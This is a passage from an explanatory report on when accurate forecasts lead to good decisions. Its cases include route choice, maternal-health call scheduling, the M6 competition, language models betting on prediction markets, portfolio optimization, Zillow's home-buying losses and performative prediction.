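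Wang, Loke and Zuo (2026), in *Autocorrelated Optimize-via-Estimate*, offer another alternative for planners who know something about the form of the uncertainty. Their method assumes a family of time-series models and picks the decision that performs best on average over the possible parameters, giving more weight to parameters that fit the data. They tested it on portfolios whose trading costs depend on the next period's trading volume. It consistently beat neural networks and random forests that forecast first and then optimized, even when the assumed family was slightly wrong. Some of the more accurate machine-learning models also led to worse decisions. Trading costs in this problem are not linear in volume, so using even a correct forecast of average volume would cause errors, and the result is therefore not evidence against ordinary forecasts of travel times.

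### When the roads change

A forecast trained for one decision can fail when that decision changes. If roadworks raise the time of the first route from 30 minutes to 60, the second route is faster for *x* below 7.95. Of the two lines fitted to the second route, the accurate one, 8*x*, puts the crossing at 7.5, and choosing routes by it loses an average of 0.2 minutes a day. The line that gave nearly perfect decisions before the roadworks, 8*x* − 15, puts the crossing at 9.4, and choosing by it loses an average of 2.4 minutes a day.

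Xu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Identification in Predict-Then-Optimize Learning*, worked out when SPO+ recovers the average costs and when it only leads to the right decisions. In their simplest example, one option is always better than the other by between 1 and 2 units. Any predicted advantage of 1 or more then minimizes the SPO+ loss, so a prediction of 100 scores as well as the true average of 1.5. This happens because the actual advantage never comes near zero, where the best decision would change. If costs are symmetric, SPO+ identifies the relevant averages if and only if every possible error would change the best decision in some cases.

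Xu and colleagues treat the practical consequence as a hypothesis. Two models with the same loss on today's problem may not do equally well on tomorrow's, but the theory does not prove that the one with more accurate averages will do better. The roadworks example shows only that it can do better. Like the hospital, a navigation service must use one forecast for many decisions, so it has good reason to prefer accurate travel times.

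Another option is to retrain the model as conditions change. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues, 2026) presents two algorithms for data and objectives that change over time. The algorithms combine smoothing with random perturbations and are the first with proven limits on regret in this setting. They outperformed two standard methods in a knapsack experiment.

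### Phone calls to mothers in India

Nearly all of these comparisons use simulations or past data, but decision-focused learning has also been tested in the field, in a phone programme for pregnant women and new mothers in India. The non-profit ARMMAN sends the women automated voice messages with health advice. Many gradually stop listening. A call from a health worker can bring some of them back, but the workers can phone only a small share of the women each week.

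Researchers model this limited-calls problem as a restless bandit. In any week, each woman is either listening or not, and her chance of changing state depends on whether a health worker calls her. The bandit is "restless" because a woman's state can change even without a call. Computing the exact best schedule for thousands of women is too hard, so the planner calculates a score for each woman, called the Whittle index, and calls those with the highest scores. The index measures the value of calling a woman now compared with not calling her, including the effect on later weeks, so it depends on the call's treatment effect.

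The planner does not know each woman's chances of changing state, so a model has to predict them from the information the programme has about her. As with routes, many errors are harmless, because a wrong prediction matters only if it moves a woman across the cut-off between those who get a call and those who don't.

An early trial showed that scheduling calls in this way can help. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of allocating calls among 23,003 women over seven weeks. The researchers estimated the women's chances of changing state by grouping those with similar histories, and did not train these estimates for the decision. Women in the bandit group had about 30% fewer drops in engagement than those in the comparison groups.

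*Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Maternal and Child Health* (Verma et al., 2023) compared the two kinds of training in a six-week trial of 9,000 women. Calls to one group followed a model trained for accuracy, calls to another followed a model trained for the quality of the resulting schedule, and a third group received the programme's usual care. The group with the decision-trained model had a statistically significant reduction in lost engagement, while the group with the accuracy-trained model did not. The paper also reports that the decision-trained model better separated women to call from women not to call.

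This result favours training for the decision, but less strongly than it may seem, because a significant effect in one group and an insignificant effect in another do not show that the two effects differ significantly. Suppose that one model prevented 60 drops in engagement and the other 30, and that each estimate had a standard error of 25. Only the first effect would be significant. If the three groups had equal size and variability, the difference of 30 between the models would also have a standard error of 25, so chance could easily explain it.

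The setting also has features that favour each kind of training. Two states are a crude description of how a person listens to health messages, so the model is probably misspecified. But data on what happens after a call are scarce when workers can call few women, and scarce data favour ordinary estimation. The trial measured listening over six weeks, so it does not show whether either way of choosing whom to call improved the health of mothers or their children.

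## Forecasts and portfolios in the M6 competition

In the M6 competition, teams' forecast accuracy and investment performance were almost unrelated. The competition, which ran from March 2022 to February 2023, tested whether investors who can forecast which assets will do best earn more than those who cannot. It was the sixth in a series of forecasting competitions begun by the researcher Spyros Makridakis, and the first in which teams submitted decisions as well as forecasts.

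Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023) describe the rules in *The M6 forecasting competition*. Over twelve four-week rounds, teams worked with 50 US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which trade like stocks and usually hold many assets. Before each round, a team gave the probability that each asset's return would rank in each fifth of the 100 returns, from lowest to highest. It also submitted a portfolio, with positive weights for assets it bought and negative weights for assets it sold short, betting that their prices would fall. The best-ranked teams shared $300,000 in prizes.

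### The two scores

The organisers judged the forecasts by the ranked probability score. For one asset, it is

RPS = (1/5) Σⱼ (Qⱼ − Fⱼ)²

Here *F*ⱼ is the forecast probability that the asset lands in fifth *j* or a lower one, and *Q*ⱼ is 1 if it did and 0 if not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and near misses add less to the score than wide ones. A team that gives the highest fifth a probability of 0.6 and each of the others 0.1 scores 0.06 if the asset lands in the highest fifth, 0.10 if it lands in the next one down and 0.46 if it lands in the lowest. The benchmark forecast gave every fifth a probability of 0.2 and averaged 0.16 in every round, because 20 assets always landed in each fifth.

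The portfolio score was a version of the information ratio, which divides the portfolio's total return by the standard deviation of its daily returns. Doubling every position roughly doubles both numbers, so a team could not raise its score just by betting more. The benchmark portfolio had 1% of its money in each asset.

### What the teams achieved

Of the 163 teams that took part from the first round, 38 (23.3%) beat the benchmark forecast and 47 (28.8%) beat the benchmark portfolio. Eleven teams (6.7%) beat both, which is about the number we would expect if the two achievements were unrelated (38 × 47 / 163 ≈ 11).

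Among the 138 teams that submitted their own forecasts, the correlation between forecast and investment scores was 0.04. The best forecasters built relatively inefficient portfolios on average, and the best investors' forecasts ranged from good to poor. The 15 best investors did not put more money into the assets they forecast most accurately. In the published version of the paper, Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2025) again report a "limited connection between submitted forecasts and investment decisions".

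The preprint found a closer link among the top teams, with an R-squared of 0.099 between their two ranks, so one rank explains about a tenth of the variation in the other. When Makridakis and colleagues selected teams by their combined rank, the correlation peaked at 0.7 for the top 20% and fell to 0.12 for the top 5%. But selecting teams this way changes the correlation, because a team that does badly on one score can enter the group only by doing very well on the other. These figures are therefore weak evidence on whether forecasting skill helps an investor.

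### Why better forecasters did not earn more

Very little was predictable. The most accurate team scored 0.1565, 2.2% better than the benchmark, and even that improvement may have been of little use for choosing what to buy. Vilar (2024), whose entry came fifth overall, explains in *Quasi-average predictions and regression to the trend* that his forecasts gained mainly from stocks being more volatile than ETFs, which means that stocks land more often in both the highest and the lowest fifth.

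In an invented example, stocks land in the top and bottom fifths 28% of the time each and ETFs only 12% each, with the rest spread almost evenly over the middle. A team that knew only this would average 0.1571, slightly better than the 0.1573 that put Vilar eighth for forecasting. Yet stocks and ETFs have the same average rank in this example, so the forecast gives no reason to buy one and short the other. It does show which assets are riskier, which can help make a portfolio's returns steadier. Vilar calls forecasting performance "largely non-actionable".

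Luck had a large effect on the investment scores. Over the competition's roughly 240 trading days, the information ratio of a portfolio with zero expected return has a standard deviation of about √240, or 15.5. An excellent fund, whose expected yearly return equals the standard deviation of its yearly returns, would have an average ratio of only about 15. In *M6 Investment Challenge*, Staněk (2024) tested whether all the teams could have had the same expected ratio and got a p-value of 0.93, so the results are compatible with no differences in skill. When he simulated teams that picked portfolios at random, the cutoff for the top 1% averaged 29.8, compared with 26.2 in the actual competition. *Unraveling the effect of engagement and consistency* (Kaltsounis, Theodorou and colleagues, 2025) also identifies many cases in which luck gave teams an advantage.

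This much noise can hide a real link. Suppose that forecasting skill completely determined investing skill, but investing skill accounted for only 5% of the variation in investment scores. Even a perfect measure of forecasting skill would then have a correlation of only √0.05, or 0.22, with investment scores. With 138 teams, the observed correlation of 0.04 has a margin of error of about 0.17, so the true correlation could be nearly as high as 0.22. M6 is therefore good evidence that accuracy was a poor guide to who would do well in one year, but weak evidence that accurate forecasts are useless to investors.

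The prizes also rewarded gambling, because they depended on rank. Most teams mainly bought assets, so a team with a similar portfolio earned similar returns to theirs. Staněk's strategy for finishing first was to take many short positions when behind and imitate the other teams when ahead. In simulated competitions, it came first 1.9% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a typical portfolio, although its expected ratio was −6.8 instead of 3.0. Equal weighting had the highest expected ratio of the three, 6.4, but came first only 0.1% of the time.

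The real leaderboard fits this account. Teams with an above-median share of long positions took only one of the 25 top-five places across the four quarters and the full year. Teams with many short positions were also common at the bottom. Some may have shorted assets because they expected prices to fall, but the ranking rewarded them for being different whatever their reason.

The forecasts also left out much of what an investor needs. An asset in the highest fifth might have gained 3% or 30%, and in a bad month it might have lost money. Separate probabilities for each asset don't show which ones move together. If two assets have the same expected return and volatility, splitting the money equally between them cuts the standard deviation by 29% when their returns are uncorrelated, but by less than 3% when the correlation is 0.9. Grid operators have the same difficulty when they have only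 separate forecasts for each place.

Finally, some teams did not base their portfolios on their forecasts. Makridakis and colleagues compared each team's predicted ranks with its portfolio weights and classed some entries as disconnected or even opposed. Vilar forecast from long-run frequencies but bought stocks by a separate rule, choosing those that had beaten half of all assets over 120 days without being among the very best over the last 40. For such teams, we can't tell from the correlation between forecasting and investment scores how useful the forecasts were for investing. But disconnection isn't the whole explanation, because even the best investors among the teams whose forecasts and portfolios were clearly connected did not favour the assets they forecast well.

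### The optimizer's curse

Using the forecasts more directly has its own risk, because the option with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated. Suppose three options are equally good, and the planner's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but if the planner picks the option with the highest estimate, that estimate will be too high by 0.85 on average. With ten options the average overestimate is 1.54, and with a hundred it is 2.51. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

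The options don't have to be equally good. Let μᵢ be the true value of option *i* and *V*ᵢ an unbiased estimate of it. Call the chosen option *s* and the truly best one *b*. The planner chose *s* because *V*ₛ was at least as high as *V*_b, so

E[Vₛ] ≥ E[V_b] = μ_b ≥ E[μₛ]

On average, the estimate for the chosen option is at least as high as its true value, and usually higher. This happens even if nobody exploits the planner's errors, unlike adverse selection, in which better-informed sellers make the choice.

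If three options are equally good, the planner is disappointed but loses nothing by the choice. The planner can lose when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose ten options are each worth 0, with the same errors as before, and an eleventh is certain to be worth 0.5. The planner should take the eleventh, but at least one of the ten will look better 97.5% of the time.

The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards what is typical of such options:

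shrunk estimate = m + k(V − m), with k = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here *m* is the average true value of such options, τ is the standard deviation of their true values and σ is the standard deviation of the estimation error. The noisier the estimate, the closer it moves to the average. If experience shows that options like these ten have an average value of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, then *k* is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. One of them now looks better than the certain 0.5 only if its original estimate is above 2.5, which happens 6% of the time. If all the estimates were equally noisy and shrank towards the same average, the ranking would stay the same, but the planner would no longer expect too much from the winner.

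### How portfolio optimizers magnify errors

A portfolio optimizer can do more damage than a planner who picks one option, because it can bet heavily on small differences. The standard method, which Harry Markowitz developed in the 1950s, chooses the weights *w* that maximize

w · μ − λ wᵀΣw

where μ lists the expected returns, λ measures the investor's dislike of risk, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each return varies and how the returns move together. For two equally volatile assets with correlation ρ, the best weights are in the proportion (μ₁ − ρμ₂) to (μ₂ − ρμ₁).

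Suppose both assets truly have an expected return of 5% a year and a standard deviation of 20%, with a correlation of 0.9. The table shows the ratio of return to standard deviation that the planner expects and the portfolio's true ratio.

| Estimated returns | Weights | Ratio expected | True ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 50% and 50% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 5.1% and 4.9% | 69% and 31% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
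| 5.5% and 4.5% | 145% and −45% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 6% and 4% | 240% and −140% | 0.34 | 0.19 |

When two assets move together, an error of one percentage point in each estimated return can turn an even split into a large bet on one asset against the other. The optimizer treats the assets as near substitutes, so any gap between their estimated returns looks like an almost riskless profit. The portfolio that looks best according to the estimates can therefore perform badly.

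Errors of this size are normal. Even with ten years of returns, the estimated gap between these two assets would have a standard error of 2.8 points, more than the gap of 2 in the last row. If the true expected returns of similar assets typically differ by about 1 point, the shrinkage formula multiplies the estimated gap by 1/(1 + 8), or a ninth. That brings the planner close to the second row.

Equal weighting goes further and ignores the estimates altogether. In 2009, Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared it with 14 optimization methods on seven datasets, and none of the methods was consistently better. They calculated that the basic optimization method would need about 3,000 months of data, or 250 years, to beat equal weighting with 25 assets. Equal weighting can't take advantage of any real differences between assets, but with much less data than that, the optimizer's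 errors usually do more harm.

Investors can shrink the covariance matrix too. For M6's 100 assets, the matrix contains 4,950 separate correlations, but a year provides only about 250 trading days of data to estimate them. Makridakis and colleagues doubt that any modern portfolio method uses the full matrix without simplifying it. A common simplification is to assume that a few shared factors, such as the overall market, drive most of the joint movement. Volatility is easier to forecast than returns because it tends to persist.

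Many M6 forecasts would also have improved with shrinkage. Even for the 38 teams that beat the benchmark, events they gave a probability above 0.3 happened less often than forecast. Averaging different teams' forecasts makes them less extreme, and the average across all 138 teams beat the benchmark, although most individual teams did not.

### Language models that forecast and bet

Each M6 team could ignore its own forecasts when choosing its portfolio. Researchers can prevent this by having language models forecast events on prediction markets and using a fixed rule to turn the forecasts into bets. A contract on such a market pays $1 if an event happens, so its price serves as the market's probability. Harford, in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), reports that the best specialised AI forecasters now score about as high as "superforecasters", people with exceptional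 forecasting records, although the two groups answered different questions.

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) introduced the Prophet Arena benchmark in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*. They gave 23 models, counting variants, the same news and prices for 1,367 events on the Kalshi exchange, mostly in sports. A betting rule staked $1 in each market on whichever side the model's forecast implied was underpriced. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0).

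The models ranked very differently on accuracy and returns. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort was the most accurate but came sixth for returns. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best return and came ninth for accuracy, while GPT-4o was second for returns and fifteenth for accuracy. The rank correlation between accuracy and returns across all 23 models is about 0.15. Every model lost money, getting back between $0.81 and $0.98 per dollar on average. The margins of error on these returns run from about $0.04 to $0.12, so noise accounts for much of the ranking by returns.

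Long shots add to the noise in betting returns. The University of Chicago's *Breaking new ground in machine learning and AI* describes a bet by the model o3-mini, which gave Toronto's football club a 30% chance of winning when the price implied 11%. Toronto won, and the bet returned nine times the stake. Across all its bets, o3-mini finished in the middle of the rankings.

The two rankings could differ even without noise. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an event has a true probability of 0.6, and a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs $0.50. A forecast of 0.45 is closer to the truth than one of 0.9, but it leads to a bet against the event, which loses $0.10 per contract on average. The forecast of 0.9 leads to a bet on the event, which gains $0.10 on average. As with decision loss on roads, the result depends only on which side of the boundary the forecast falls, and here the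 boundary is the contract's price.

A rule that also uses the size of the disagreement brings accuracy and profit closer together. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) study a rule that buys contracts in proportion to *p* − *q*, the forecast minus the price. If the true probability is *r* and the bettor buys 2(*p* − *q*) contracts, the expected profit before trading costs is

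2(p − q)(r − q) = [(q − r)² − (p − r)²] + (p − q)²

The part in square brackets is the forecaster's advantage in accuracy over the market, and the last term is the size of the disagreement. A forecaster who is more accurate than the market therefore always has a positive expected profit. A less accurate one can profit too, like the forecaster who said 0.9.

Gu and colleagues simulated this rule and several others on 94,453 forecasts by 18 models. The table covers the five entries they selected from the top forecasters, including two that use GPT-5.5 with different prompts.

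| Model | Advantage over the market (Brier) | Return, bets proportional to disagreement | Return, largest disagreements only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.0076 | +38.9% | +8.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +0.0039 | +29.0% | +2.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.0033 | +26.7% | +4.3% |
| GPT-5.5, prompt C | −0.0056 | +7.3% | −1.5% |
| GPT-5.5, prompt B | −0.0059 | +16.8% | +3.8% |

Under the proportional rule, these models rank almost the same by accuracy as by returns, with only the two versions of GPT-5.5 swapping places. The choice of rule matters more than the choice of model. The Kelly criterion, a standard formula for making wealth grow as fast as possible, assumes the forecast is correct and can bet heavily when it is confident. Under this rule, four of the five entries lost almost their whole stake. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Sol, made an enormous gain, but with an equally large margin of error.

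The returns in the table are probably higher than real trading would produce. The simulations assumed that bets did not move prices. Most of the 18 models lost money, and the five come from the top of the list, so the optimizer's curse applies to their results as well. One of the researchers also works for Kalshi's research arm. In a live test on Kalshi, Gemini 3 turned $200 into $361 in 26 days, a return of 80%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%.

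Accuracy and profit can agree more closely for human and statistical forecasters. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compared forecasts of the 2024 US presidential election. In the national race and the battleground states, the Brier score and a test of trading profits both ranked prediction markets first, bookmakers second and poll-based models last.

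## Zillow's purchases of homes at predicted prices

From 2018 to 2021, Zillow, the most visited property website in the United States, bid for people's homes through a business called Zillow Offers. This was riskier than an ordinary bet on a forecast, because the owners chose which bids to accept and knew more about their homes than Zillow did.

Zillow had published automated estimates of home values, called Zestimates, since 2006. Its Zillow Offers business used algorithms to value a home, offered the owner cash, made light repairs and put the home back on the market. Companies that do this are known as iBuyers. The owner avoids months of waiting for a buyer, and the company hopes to earn a fee and a small gain on the resale.

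### How the business grew and closed

Zillow had to forecast a home's sale price three to six months ahead. In a letter to shareholders quoted by WRAL TechWire, the company said it aimed to be "a market maker, not a market risk taker". It wanted its average return on a home, after direct costs, to stay within two percentage points of zero.

The costs left little room for error. Zillow's *Reported Consolidated Results* give these averages for the homes it sold in the third quarter of 2021:

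| Item | Average per home |
|---|---|
| Sale price | $386,772 |
| Purchase price | $354,482 |
| Renovation | $7,369 |
| Holding costs | $2,412 |
| Selling costs | $13,326 |
| Interest | $2,102 |
| Return | $7,081 |

The return was 1.8% of the sale price, so paying 2% more for each home would have wiped it out.

Zillow's home sales grew from 5,337 in 2020 to 15,436 in 2021, according to its annual report, *Form 10-K*. In the third quarter of 2021, it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021), so its inventory tripled in three months, from about 3,100 homes to 9,790.

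On October 18, 2021, Zillow stopped signing new contracts for the rest of the year, saying it lacked the capacity to renovate and process homes. On November 2, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million, about 7.5% of what the homes in stock had cost, because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had already agreed to buy.

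Rich Barton, the chief executive, blamed the forecasts. On Zillow's earnings call (2021), he said that the return on an average home had swung from a gain of 5.76% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. He decided against adjusting the models and carrying on, because he thought it naive to assume that disruptions like the pandemic would not recur. The business also needed to be large to make steady profits, and at that size forecast errors like these would put too much capital at risk.

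In the end, Zillow lost less on the homes than it had feared. Its write-downs for the year were $407.9 million, of which only about $104 million came from the fourth quarter. Zillow (2022) told shareholders in February that it was selling homes faster and on better terms than it had expected. Even so, the division that contained Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax in 2021.

### How an unbiased estimate leads to overpaying

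Suppose every home is worth 100 and a buyer's estimates are right on average. A third are 6 too high, a third are exact and a third are 6 too low. The buyer offers 2 less than its estimate. Owners know what their homes are worth, but will accept as little as 97 for a quick sale.

| Estimate | Offer | Owner's answer | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | 104 | Accepts | −4 |
| 100 | 98 | Accepts | 2 |
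| 94 | 92 | Refuses | – |

The average offer is 98, or 2% below value. But the buyer gets only the first two kinds of home, and pays an average of 101, or 1% above value. This is adverse selection, which differs from the optimizer's curse in that the owners' choices, rather than the buyer's own, select for the buyer's errors. The economist George Akerlof made the problem famous in 1970 with the example of used cars, whose sellers know which ones are bad.

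The buyer's mistake is to ask what a home is worth on average, when it should ask what a home is worth if the owner accepts. For a home of unknown value *V* and an offer *o*, the expected gain is

P(accept) × (E[V | accept] − o)

The plug-in rule uses E[*V*] instead of E[*V* | accept]. In the example all homes have the same value, so the same error shows up in the price, because the buyer gets only the homes it has overvalued.

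Offering less is a costly remedy. The figures below are for the same owners, but the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 6, so half of all estimates are within about 4% of the true value.

| Offer, relative to the estimate | Owners who accept | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to it | 69% | 103.1 |
| 2 below | 57% | 102.2 |
| 5 below | 37% | 101.1 |
| 10 below | 12% | 100.0 |

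More accurate estimates work better than caution, because a cautious buyer has to turn most owners away just to break even. If the errors in the first example were only 1 in either direction, offers of 97, 98 and 99 would all be acceptable, and the buyer would keep its full margin of 2.

According to Zillow's annual report, the median error of the Zestimate is 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for other homes. The estimate is more accurate for listed homes partly because it uses the owner's asking price. Zillow says most of the homes that Zillow Offers bought were not yet listed, so the larger figure is more relevant. It is still only a rough guide, because it measures the error of the public estimate and not of Zillow's final offers.

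### Where iBuyers trade

In *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (2020), Buchak, Matvos and colleagues looked for adverse selection in records of home sales from 2013 to 2018 in Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and Gwinnett County, near Atlanta. They identified more than 6,000 purchases and sales by five iBuyers, including Opendoor and Zillow. In Phoenix, the iBuyers' share of sales rose from about 1% in 2015 to 6% in 2018.

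The iBuyers paid 3.6% less than other buyers for similar homes in the same area and quarter, which cost the average seller about $9,000. They later sold the homes for 1.6% more than other sellers did, giving them a spread of about 5% before renovation, financing and staff. The spread alone would not have covered costs like Zillow's, about 7% of the purchase price in the table above, but iBuyers also charged sellers a fee of 6.5% to 7.5%.

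The iBuyers' choice of homes suggests that they knew the limits of their estimates. Buchak and colleagues fitted a simple pricing formula to sales from before the iBuyers arrived and used it to find which kinds of home are hard to value. The iBuyers bought none of the quarter of homes that were hardest to value. They also avoided homes with less than a 20% chance of selling within three months, although the owners of such homes have the most to gain from a quick sale. When iBuyers did buy homes that were hard to value, they earned less on them, as we would expect from adverse selection.

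The same formula explained over 80% of the variation in the prices of iBuyers' deals, compared with 68% for other deals. Other buyers probably used information that the formula lacks, such as the view or the state of the house next door, and owners usually have that information too.

The researchers built a model of a housing market in which some owners are in a hurry to sell, and set its parameters to match the data. They then changed one feature at a time to separate the causes.

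| Change to the model | iBuyers' share of sales |
|---|---|
| None | About 5% |
| iBuyers cannot tell better homes from worse ones beyond the features a contract can cover | Just above 1% |
| iBuyers have perfect information but cannot buy quickly | Close to 0% |
| iBuyers have perfect technology | 20% |

Speed matters even more than accuracy in this model, because almost all the owners who sell to iBuyers are in a hurry. A careful inspection would reduce the pricing error, but the delay would take away the owner's reason to sell to an iBuyer. Better forecasts help, but empty homes still cost iBuyers money. If iBuyers could easily rent out homes while waiting to sell them, their market share would almost triple.

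The model also predicts trouble for iBuyers in very hot markets. When any home sells within days, owners of good homes have little reason to accept a discount, so the few owners who do sell to an iBuyer mostly have worse homes. These results depend on the model's assumptions. The sales data end in 2018, before most of Zillow's purchases, so they show the risks of the business but not what caused Zillow's losses.

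### Weighing the explanations for Zillow's losses

The housing market slowed in 2021 but did not crash. Fortune (2021) cites Bank of America figures for homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000, the range where Zillow seems to have been most active. Year-on-year growth in the number sold fell from 48% in May to about 3%. In October, Zillow (2021) still forecast that home values would rise by 13.6% over the following year.

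A slowdown in price growth is enough to hurt a buyer that has already paid for future growth. If the buyer expects prices to rise by 1.5% a month for four months and they rise by only 0.5%, the home will sell for about 4% less than planned. This error affects every home at once. Independent errors of 6% on 9,790 homes would mostly cancel out, leaving an average error of about 0.06%, but a shared error of 6% would not cancel out and would come to about $240 million across Zillow's homes. Shared errors therefore best explain why returns swung so far in both directions.

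Adverse selection alone cannot explain the swing, since it would also have been present in the second quarter, when Zillow made an unusually high return. *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"*, a teaching case from the University of Virginia's Darden business school, presents adverse selection as one possible reason for the failure. This explanation is more convincing when combined with errors shared by all the estimates. Suppose that, in the earlier example with normal errors and offers 2 below the estimate, all estimates are 5 too high in one quarter and 5 too low in another. When the estimates are too high, 84% of owners accept, at an average price of 104.7. When they are too low, only 25% accept, at 100.6. The forecasts are right on average over the two quarters, but the buyer makes more than 75% of its purchases when they are too high.

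Zillow's record purchases in the third quarter fit this pattern, but they would also fit a deliberate decision to bid more. According to an anonymous post on the trading site TradingView, *Zillow Time to print some spreads on calls*, the company adjusted its algorithms to make higher offers as prices soared, and then won more homes than it could handle. The post is weak evidence, although Zillow's need for scale gave it a motive. Zillow said in its annual report that it paid too much "unintentionally". Both accounts could be true, because a company can raise its offers on purpose without intending to exceed the resale price. If Zillow did raise its offers on purpose, part of its loss came from that choice, and a better forecast might not have prevented that part.

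Zillow initially blamed limited renovation capacity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) noted that overpayment soon emerged as the larger problem, and the company's figures support this. Holding costs and interest came to $4,514 for an average home sold after 74 days, or about $61 a day. At that rate, a further two months would have cost about $3,700, while the write-down averaged about $31,000 for each home in stock. Delays did make the forecasting problem worse, because prices had more time to change while homes waited for repairs.

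One sale shows how hard it is to separate the causes. Fortune (2022) describes a house that Zillow bought for $350,000, listed almost immediately for $366,000 and sold three months later for $329,000. The market may have slowed, the offer may have been too generous, or the owner may have known of a fault that the algorithm missed. A better test would compare the homes Zillow bought with those whose owners refused its offers. If both groups later sold for equally far below Zillow's estimates, the cause would be an error common to both. If the homes it bought sold further below the estimates, that would point to adverse selection. Zillow would have had plenty of data for the comparison, since only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to it.

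### Opendoor's record

Opendoor, the largest iBuyer, faced the same market but did better in 2021. According to its shareholder reports, it bought about 15,000 homes in the third quarter, over 50% more than Zillow, without a comparable write-down. The market slowdown therefore cannot fully explain Zillow's losses. Zillow must also have set worse prices, chosen worse homes, or resold them more slowly.

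But Opendoor was still exposed to shared errors. When mortgage rates rose sharply in 2022, it wrote down the value of its homes by $573 million in the third quarter. It lost about $1.4 billion that year and lost money every year from 2021 to 2024. It also lowered its offers relative to its estimates of value, and its sales fell from about 39,000 homes in 2022 to about 14,000 in 2024. The table of offers shows the same trade-off between price and volume, although high mortgage rates also kept many owners from moving. Redfin, another property website, closed its own home-buying business in November 2022.

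### Forecasts that change what they predict

An iBuyer's pricing rule determines which homes it buys, and therefore which data it can learn from. Juan Perdomo and colleagues developed a general framework for such problems in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcomes it is meant to predict. They write *D*(θ) for the data distribution that results when a company uses a model with parameters θ, whereas ordinary forecasting assumes one fixed distribution.

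The usual response to changing data is to retrain. Each new model minimizes the average loss ℓ, such as the squared error, on the data that the last model produced:

θₜ₊₁ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if this step leaves it unchanged. It is then the best model for the data that its own use produces.

In the example of three kinds of estimate, the buyer first gets the homes it valued at 106 and 100. On average they are worth 3 less than it estimated, so it cuts all its estimates by 3. Its offers become 101, 95 and 89, and only the first kind of owner accepts. The buyer has again overvalued its purchases by 3, so it cuts its estimates by 3 more and offers 98, 92 and 86. The first kind of owner still accepts, and retraining has reached a stable point because the estimate for those homes is now exactly 100, which is what they are worth.

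The buyer has stopped losing money, but it now buys from a third of owners instead of two thirds. Its offers still aren't the best it could make. It gains 2 on each home and could gain 3 by offering 1 less, because those owners would accept 97. Retraining corrects the forecast for the homes the buyer gets, but it does not account for how a different offer would change the buyer's profit or which owners accept.

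A stable model may not even have the lowest forecasting error. Suppose a website publishes one probability θ that any home will sell within a month, and a higher figure attracts more buyers, so that the true probability is 0.2 + 0.4θ. Starting from 0.2, retraining raises the forecast to 0.28, then 0.312, and eventually to one third. A third of homes then sell, so the forecast is calibrated, and its average squared error is 0.222. If the site published 0 instead, 20% of homes would sell and the error would be 0.2. The false forecast has a lower error because it discourages buyers, which makes the outcome easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues use the term "performatively optimal" for the model with the lowest loss once its own effect on the data is counted. That model can be worse for people selling their homes, as in this example.

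Retraining doesn't always converge. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does if the loss is smooth and sufficiently curved and the data respond only weakly to the model. In the website example, each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by 0.4. If raising the published probability raised the true one by a larger amount, the distance would grow instead. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that, under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together when the data respond weakly.

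In *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, Fu, Jin and Liu (2022) studied how strongly home prices in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh respond to Zillow's published estimates. Simply comparing estimates with prices would mislead, because a desirable home has both a high estimate and a high price. They therefore used three occasions in 2019 when Zillow updated its algorithm and many estimates changed suddenly, even though the homes had not changed.

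A 1% higher estimate before listing led owners to ask 0.73% more. Once the asking price was set, a 1% higher estimate raised the sale price by a further 0.08%. Zillow then used the asking and sale prices, which its estimates had influenced, to update its estimates for that home and similar ones.

An error that circulates this way shrinks at each step, because each step passes on only part of it. Even if homes always sold at the asking price and the next estimate copied the last sale, an initial error of 10% would fall to 7.3% after one round and about 2% after five. It should fade faster in practice because the algorithm averages over several similar homes, whose errors partly cancel. Fu and colleagues found this in simulations and then checked it against prices from the start of the pandemic. Just after the US declared a national emergency in March 2020, prices were unusually high in some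 areas and unusually low in others, but the gaps closed within a few months.

These results concern published estimates, and buying homes affects prices more directly. Buchak and colleagues found that after iBuyers entered a market, prices rose and homes sold faster, even in sales that did not involve iBuyers. Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021, about 0.6% of nationwide home sales in a typical quarter that year and too few to explain the national boom. But it bought in selected cities and price ranges, where its bids could have raised the recent sale prices that its algorithms used to value the next home.

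## Whom to target with retention offers and reminders

In the early 2010s, mobile phone companies lost 15% to 30% of their subscribers each year, according to Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone*. Businesses call this loss churn, and many try to reduce it by offering a discount or gift to customers who seem about to leave. They usually train a model to predict each customer's risk of leaving, then make offers to those at highest risk.

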